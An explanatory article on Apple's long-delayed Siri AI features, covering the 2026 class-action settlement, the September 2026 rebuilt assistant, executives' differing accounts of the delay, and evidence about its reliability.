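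Judge Noël Wise gave preliminary approval to the settlement in July 2026. Five of the plaintiffs had objected that some customers' claims were worth more than others, but the judge found that the Siri features had the same value on every eligible phone. *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) states that the settlement is not an admission of liability and that the court has not decided the merits. Apple said it had settled claims about "the availability of two additional features". MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026) reported that customers have until 21 December 2026 to claim and that the final hearing is on 24 February 2027.

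The settlement therefore doesn't establish whether Apple misled anyone. The customers' lawyers reviewed tens of thousands of pages, including internal messages about the features' development and timing, and obtained sworn testimony from Apple staff. A trial might have made public what Apple's engineers knew when the Ramsey advert aired.

A separate lawsuit by shareholders could still do so. They accuse Apple of misleading investors about Siri's readiness and about Apple's compliance with a court order in an unrelated dispute with Epic Games. Apple argues there is no proof it knew in June 2024 that the two features would take longer than expected, according to a Reuters report quoted by 9to5Mac. In February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, and both sides have finished their written arguments on that request, according to the law firm KTMC.

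## The rebuilt Siri of 2026

Apple released the missing Siri features on 14 September 2026, 27 months after first announcing them. They were part of Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that still carried a beta label.

### The June announcement

Apple introduced Siri AI at WWDC on 8 June, and its press release covers all three abilities promised in 2024 (Apple, 2026). The new Siri also uses the web to answer general questions, handles follow-up questions and keeps past conversations in a dedicated app.

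In 2024, Apple tried to avoid errors by limiting the tasks its AI could do. The rebuilt Siri takes questions on "virtually any topic," so it loses much of that protection.

MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026) reprints the text Apple issued at the September release. The table combines that text with the June announcement.

| Promised in 2024 | Apple's example for Siri AI | Left for later |
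|---|---|---|
| Personal context | Finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email | Searching for a homework assignment in Notability, a note-taking app |
| Awareness of the screen | Adding the home games on a team's website to the calendar | Nothing that Apple named |
| Actions inside apps | Drafting an email, or editing and sharing photos | Drafting an email in Microsoft Outlook, or adding a restaurant to Tripsy, a travel app |

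Support for other companies' apps was the weakest part of Siri at release. Apple described texting in WhatsApp and playing a book on Audible as things people could "continue" to do with Siri. The new examples from outside developers were all due "soon".

Apple handled this announcement more carefully than the one in 2024. Developers got a test version the same day, and reviewers were soon trying it on their own phones. Nine days after the event, Jones (2026), in *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple's claims*, repeated the keynote demonstrations with questions about personal data. In 2024 Apple had not let journalists try the equivalent features. Federighi had said in 2025 that Apple would name a date once it was ready to give developers test versions, and he did. In June Apple promised the beta for "later this year", and in September it gave the exact day.

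The underlying models were also new. In a second release that day, Apple (2026) said it had built them "in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". Stronger models should cope better with unusual requests, where Federighi said the earlier version failed. But Siri also depends on software that Apple calls the system orchestrator, which connects the model to an index of the owner's content and a set of app actions. If the index misses the email with the flight number, a better model still can't give the right arrival time. Apple did not say in either release how much the new models reduced failures.

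### What people got in September

The main terms of the launch were:

- Siri AI worked only in English at first. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* reported that those five languages would follow in October, and Apple announced an expansion to more languages on 26 October.
- It required an iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, or any iPhone 16 or later model. It also ran on the Vision Pro and on most iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or newer. Recent Apple Watches could use it with a suitable iPhone nearby.
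- In the European Union, Apple limited it to the Mac and Vision Pro.
- Apple did not offer it in China, where it said it was working through regulatory requirements.

The supported phones include every model covered by the class action settlement. American customers who bought an iPhone 16 in September 2024 for the new Siri therefore got a version of it about two years later. More expressive voices and more accurate dictation need newer hardware, such as an iPhone 17 Pro.

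Apple gave legal reasons for the limits in Europe and China, so they don't show it applying the release principle. It blamed what it called an "extreme interpretation" of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large technology platforms. Apple said the regulators' reading would force it to give any virtual assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps. This is only Apple's side of the dispute. According to a headline on the German site MacTechNews, which cited Bloomberg, Siri AI could still take a long time to reach the EU.

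Siri AI had a waiting list during testing, which Bhutani (2026) describes joining in June in *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*. A post on Apple's developer forum, *iOS 27 beta 3/4*, describes an iPhone 15 Pro that never enrolled in Siri AI and whose old Siri also stopped responding. Its writer was still adding details on 15 September, the day after the public release. It is unclear whether ordinary users also had to queue in September, though Apple said the feature "begins rolling out" on release day, which suggests some people waited.

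### Two explanations of the wait

In June 2025 Federighi attributed the delay to reliability. A year later, at a press session after WWDC, Mike Rockwell, who took charge of Siri in 2025, emphasized a different reason. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, he said that Apple had built a first version "last year", which was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri". It added tool calling, which lets a language model operate other software. "We had it working," he said, but "we didn't feel it was really delivering on the vision". Apple also had a design that needed much more extensive changes, and the team chose that one, rebuilding Siri "from the ground up".

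The two men broadly agree that Apple had a first version that worked to some degree, decided it wasn't good enough, and moved to a more ambitious design.

Federighi and Rockwell differ on why V1 wasn't good enough, since Rockwell's published remarks mention neither errors nor reliability. They also describe V2 differently. Federighi called V1 roughly half of the V2 architecture, which implies that engineers kept much of it, while Rockwell said they "tore it to the ground".

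The dates don't match either. Federighi said V1 was already working as WWDC 2024 approached, but Rockwell placed his first version in 2025. TechRadar, which was also at the session, understood him the same way in *‘We tore it to the ground’*.

Rockwell and Federighi were probably talking about the same version. Rockwell described additions to the old Siri and a more thorough redesign as the alternative, which fits V1 and V2 well. He may have said "last year" because he took over the project and Apple dropped V1 that year. But he didn't use Federighi's version names, and he could have meant a later build. In that case Apple abandoned more than one attempt, and Federighi's 2025 explanation covers only the first.

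Federighi's explanation has better support than Rockwell's. By Walker's figures, at least one request in five failed, which suggests a more basic problem than a lack of vision. Rockwell was also speaking at a product launch, where wanting something better is a more attractive explanation than repeated failure. Both reasons may have played a part, though, since a repaired V1 would still have looked limited beside the chatbots of 2026.

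Federighi said Apple holds back features that fail. Delaying a reliable feature because it isn't impressive enough is a different policy, and it is hard to reconcile with his 2024 promise to release each piece when it was ready.

### How reliable is it?

Neither Apple nor any outside tester appears to have published a measured error rate for Siri AI. The available reviews, small tests and complaints suggest that the new Siri interprets requests much better than the old one did but handles some simple jobs worse.

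Reviewers of the summer test versions were mostly positive. After two days of use, Bhutani thought the new Siri was imperfect but "off to a solid start". Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better* compares the old and new assistants on everyday tasks over a couple of weeks. In one test, the reviewer asked Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm and then asked what other alarms were set around that time. Siri found alarms for 7:33 and 7:36, and understood what "those" meant when the reviewer asked it to turn them on too. The reviewer called the new version "a clear step up" but found that a couple of its headline features "still fall flat". These versions were unfinished, so their faults are weak evidence about the September release.

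The largest test from launch week seems to be by the technology journalist David Pogue, who tried 125 requests. *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) presents the test as a guide to what the assistant can do. The results are useful to owners, but they don't show how often Siri fails, because a request that works once may fail the next time or on another phone.

Even a perfect score on 125 requests would fall just short of establishing a 98% success rate. An assistant that got 2.4% of requests wrong would still have about a 5% chance of handling all 125 without a mistake.

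Smaller tests are weaker evidence of reliability. TechRadar's *I finally got Siri AI on my iPhone* tested Siri on five tasks that its writer normally gives to ChatGPT's voice mode, and the writer was pleasantly surprised. But even the version that Apple held back would have had a one-in-three chance of completing five tasks in a row, if its success rate was at the top of Walker's range.

Complaints since the release often concern basic functions. Ten days after the launch, the programmer davep (2026) called the change "a huge step backwards" in *Siri is broken*, which describes setting timers and reminders by voice on an Apple Watch. The old Siri had done this almost instantly, but the new one took around 20 seconds when it worked and more often failed, sometimes with a message that his main device wasn't available. This may be because Siri AI on the watch depends on a nearby iPhone, whereas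 the older system could handle speech on the watch itself.

One man's experience with his watch is weak evidence, but other reports describe similar trouble. Stinson (2026), in *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now*, reported problems with lists and smart home commands in November. Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, found the new Siri better than the old one but "clearly in a testing phase", with bugs that came and went. People write about failures more readily than successes, so these accounts can't show how common the problems are.

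People may forgive an assistant for missing an obscure detail in an old email more readily than for failing to set a timer, because the old Siri handled timers well. Federighi argued in 2025 that people stop using an assistant they can't depend on. By that argument, several failed timers a week could stop them from using the more advanced features too.

Owners can switch back to the old assistant, which Stinson calls Siri Classic, and Stinson reported that iOS 27.2 brought improvements. These facts and the beta label make the release easier to defend than one that forced everybody onto unfinished software. They also mean Apple released Siri AI while still expecting to fix a fair amount of it.

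Testers could measure the new Siri's reliability properly without much difficulty. They could collect several hundred ordinary requests from many people's phones and decide in advance what counts as a failure, including answers that arrive too late to be useful. If 95% of 400 independent requests succeeded, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. Walker quoted some figures for the earlier version to his staff, so Apple very probably has them for this one.

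### Pressure to move faster

While users were complaining about bugs, Federighi was reportedly under pressure to take a bolder approach to AI. John Ternus, who became chief executive on 1 September 2026, had urged him to do so in a private meeting, according to *Apple’s New CEO Isn’t Satisfied With Siri’s AI Progress* (Quintet, 2026). Ternus was frustrated by Apple's caution while competitors were introducing assistants that work independently. The story comes from the 8 November issue of Mark Gurman's Bloomberg newsletter, Power On, and relies on unnamed sources.

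Rechsteiner (2026), in *Bericht*, adds that Ternus wanted Apple to "accelerate" its software plans and go beyond obligatory improvements to Siri. Rechsteiner and Quintet mention one meeting, while MacTechNews' *John Ternus drängt Craig Federighi zu schnellerer Software-Enwicklung und Kurskorrekturen* refers to several. None includes a comment from Apple, Ternus or Federighi. All three retell Gurman's newsletter, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm his reporting.

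Gurman described Federighi as sceptical of AI because of its effects on privacy, security, society and jobs. Those worries only partly overlap with the release principle, since a reliable feature can still expose private data or put people out of work. Gurman also reported complaints about Federighi's management, including that he argues until the other side gives up. If that is right, some of Apple's slowness may come from how it makes decisions rather than from a high standard of reliability.

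Ternus does not ask Federighi to release features that fail in any of these accounts. MacTechNews said it was unclear whether Ternus wanted shorter release cycles or just quicker planning that would leave engineers more time to build. It also reported that Apple had no plans to replace Federighi, but that Rockwell was considering leaving his post or the company.

MacTechNews reported that Apple is already trying a different schedule for the next iPhone software, iOS 28. In each eight-week phase, engineers previously had four weeks to develop features and four to combine them. For the first phase of iOS 28, Apple changed this to six weeks for development and two for combining. The extra development time could produce better-finished features, but it leaves less time to find faults that appear only when the features run together.

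The next set of Siri features will test that balance. Quintet, again citing Gurman, reported that the additions planned for iOS 27.3 and later include organising Safari tabs, editing messages and carrying out several actions in Photos. Apple's own apps could support them as early as December, and deeper links to other companies' apps might follow in spring 2027. Gurman also expected Apple to start turning Siri into an agent in 2027, so that it could continue a task without a separate command for each step. Users would then have fewer chances to catch a mistake before Siri acts on it.
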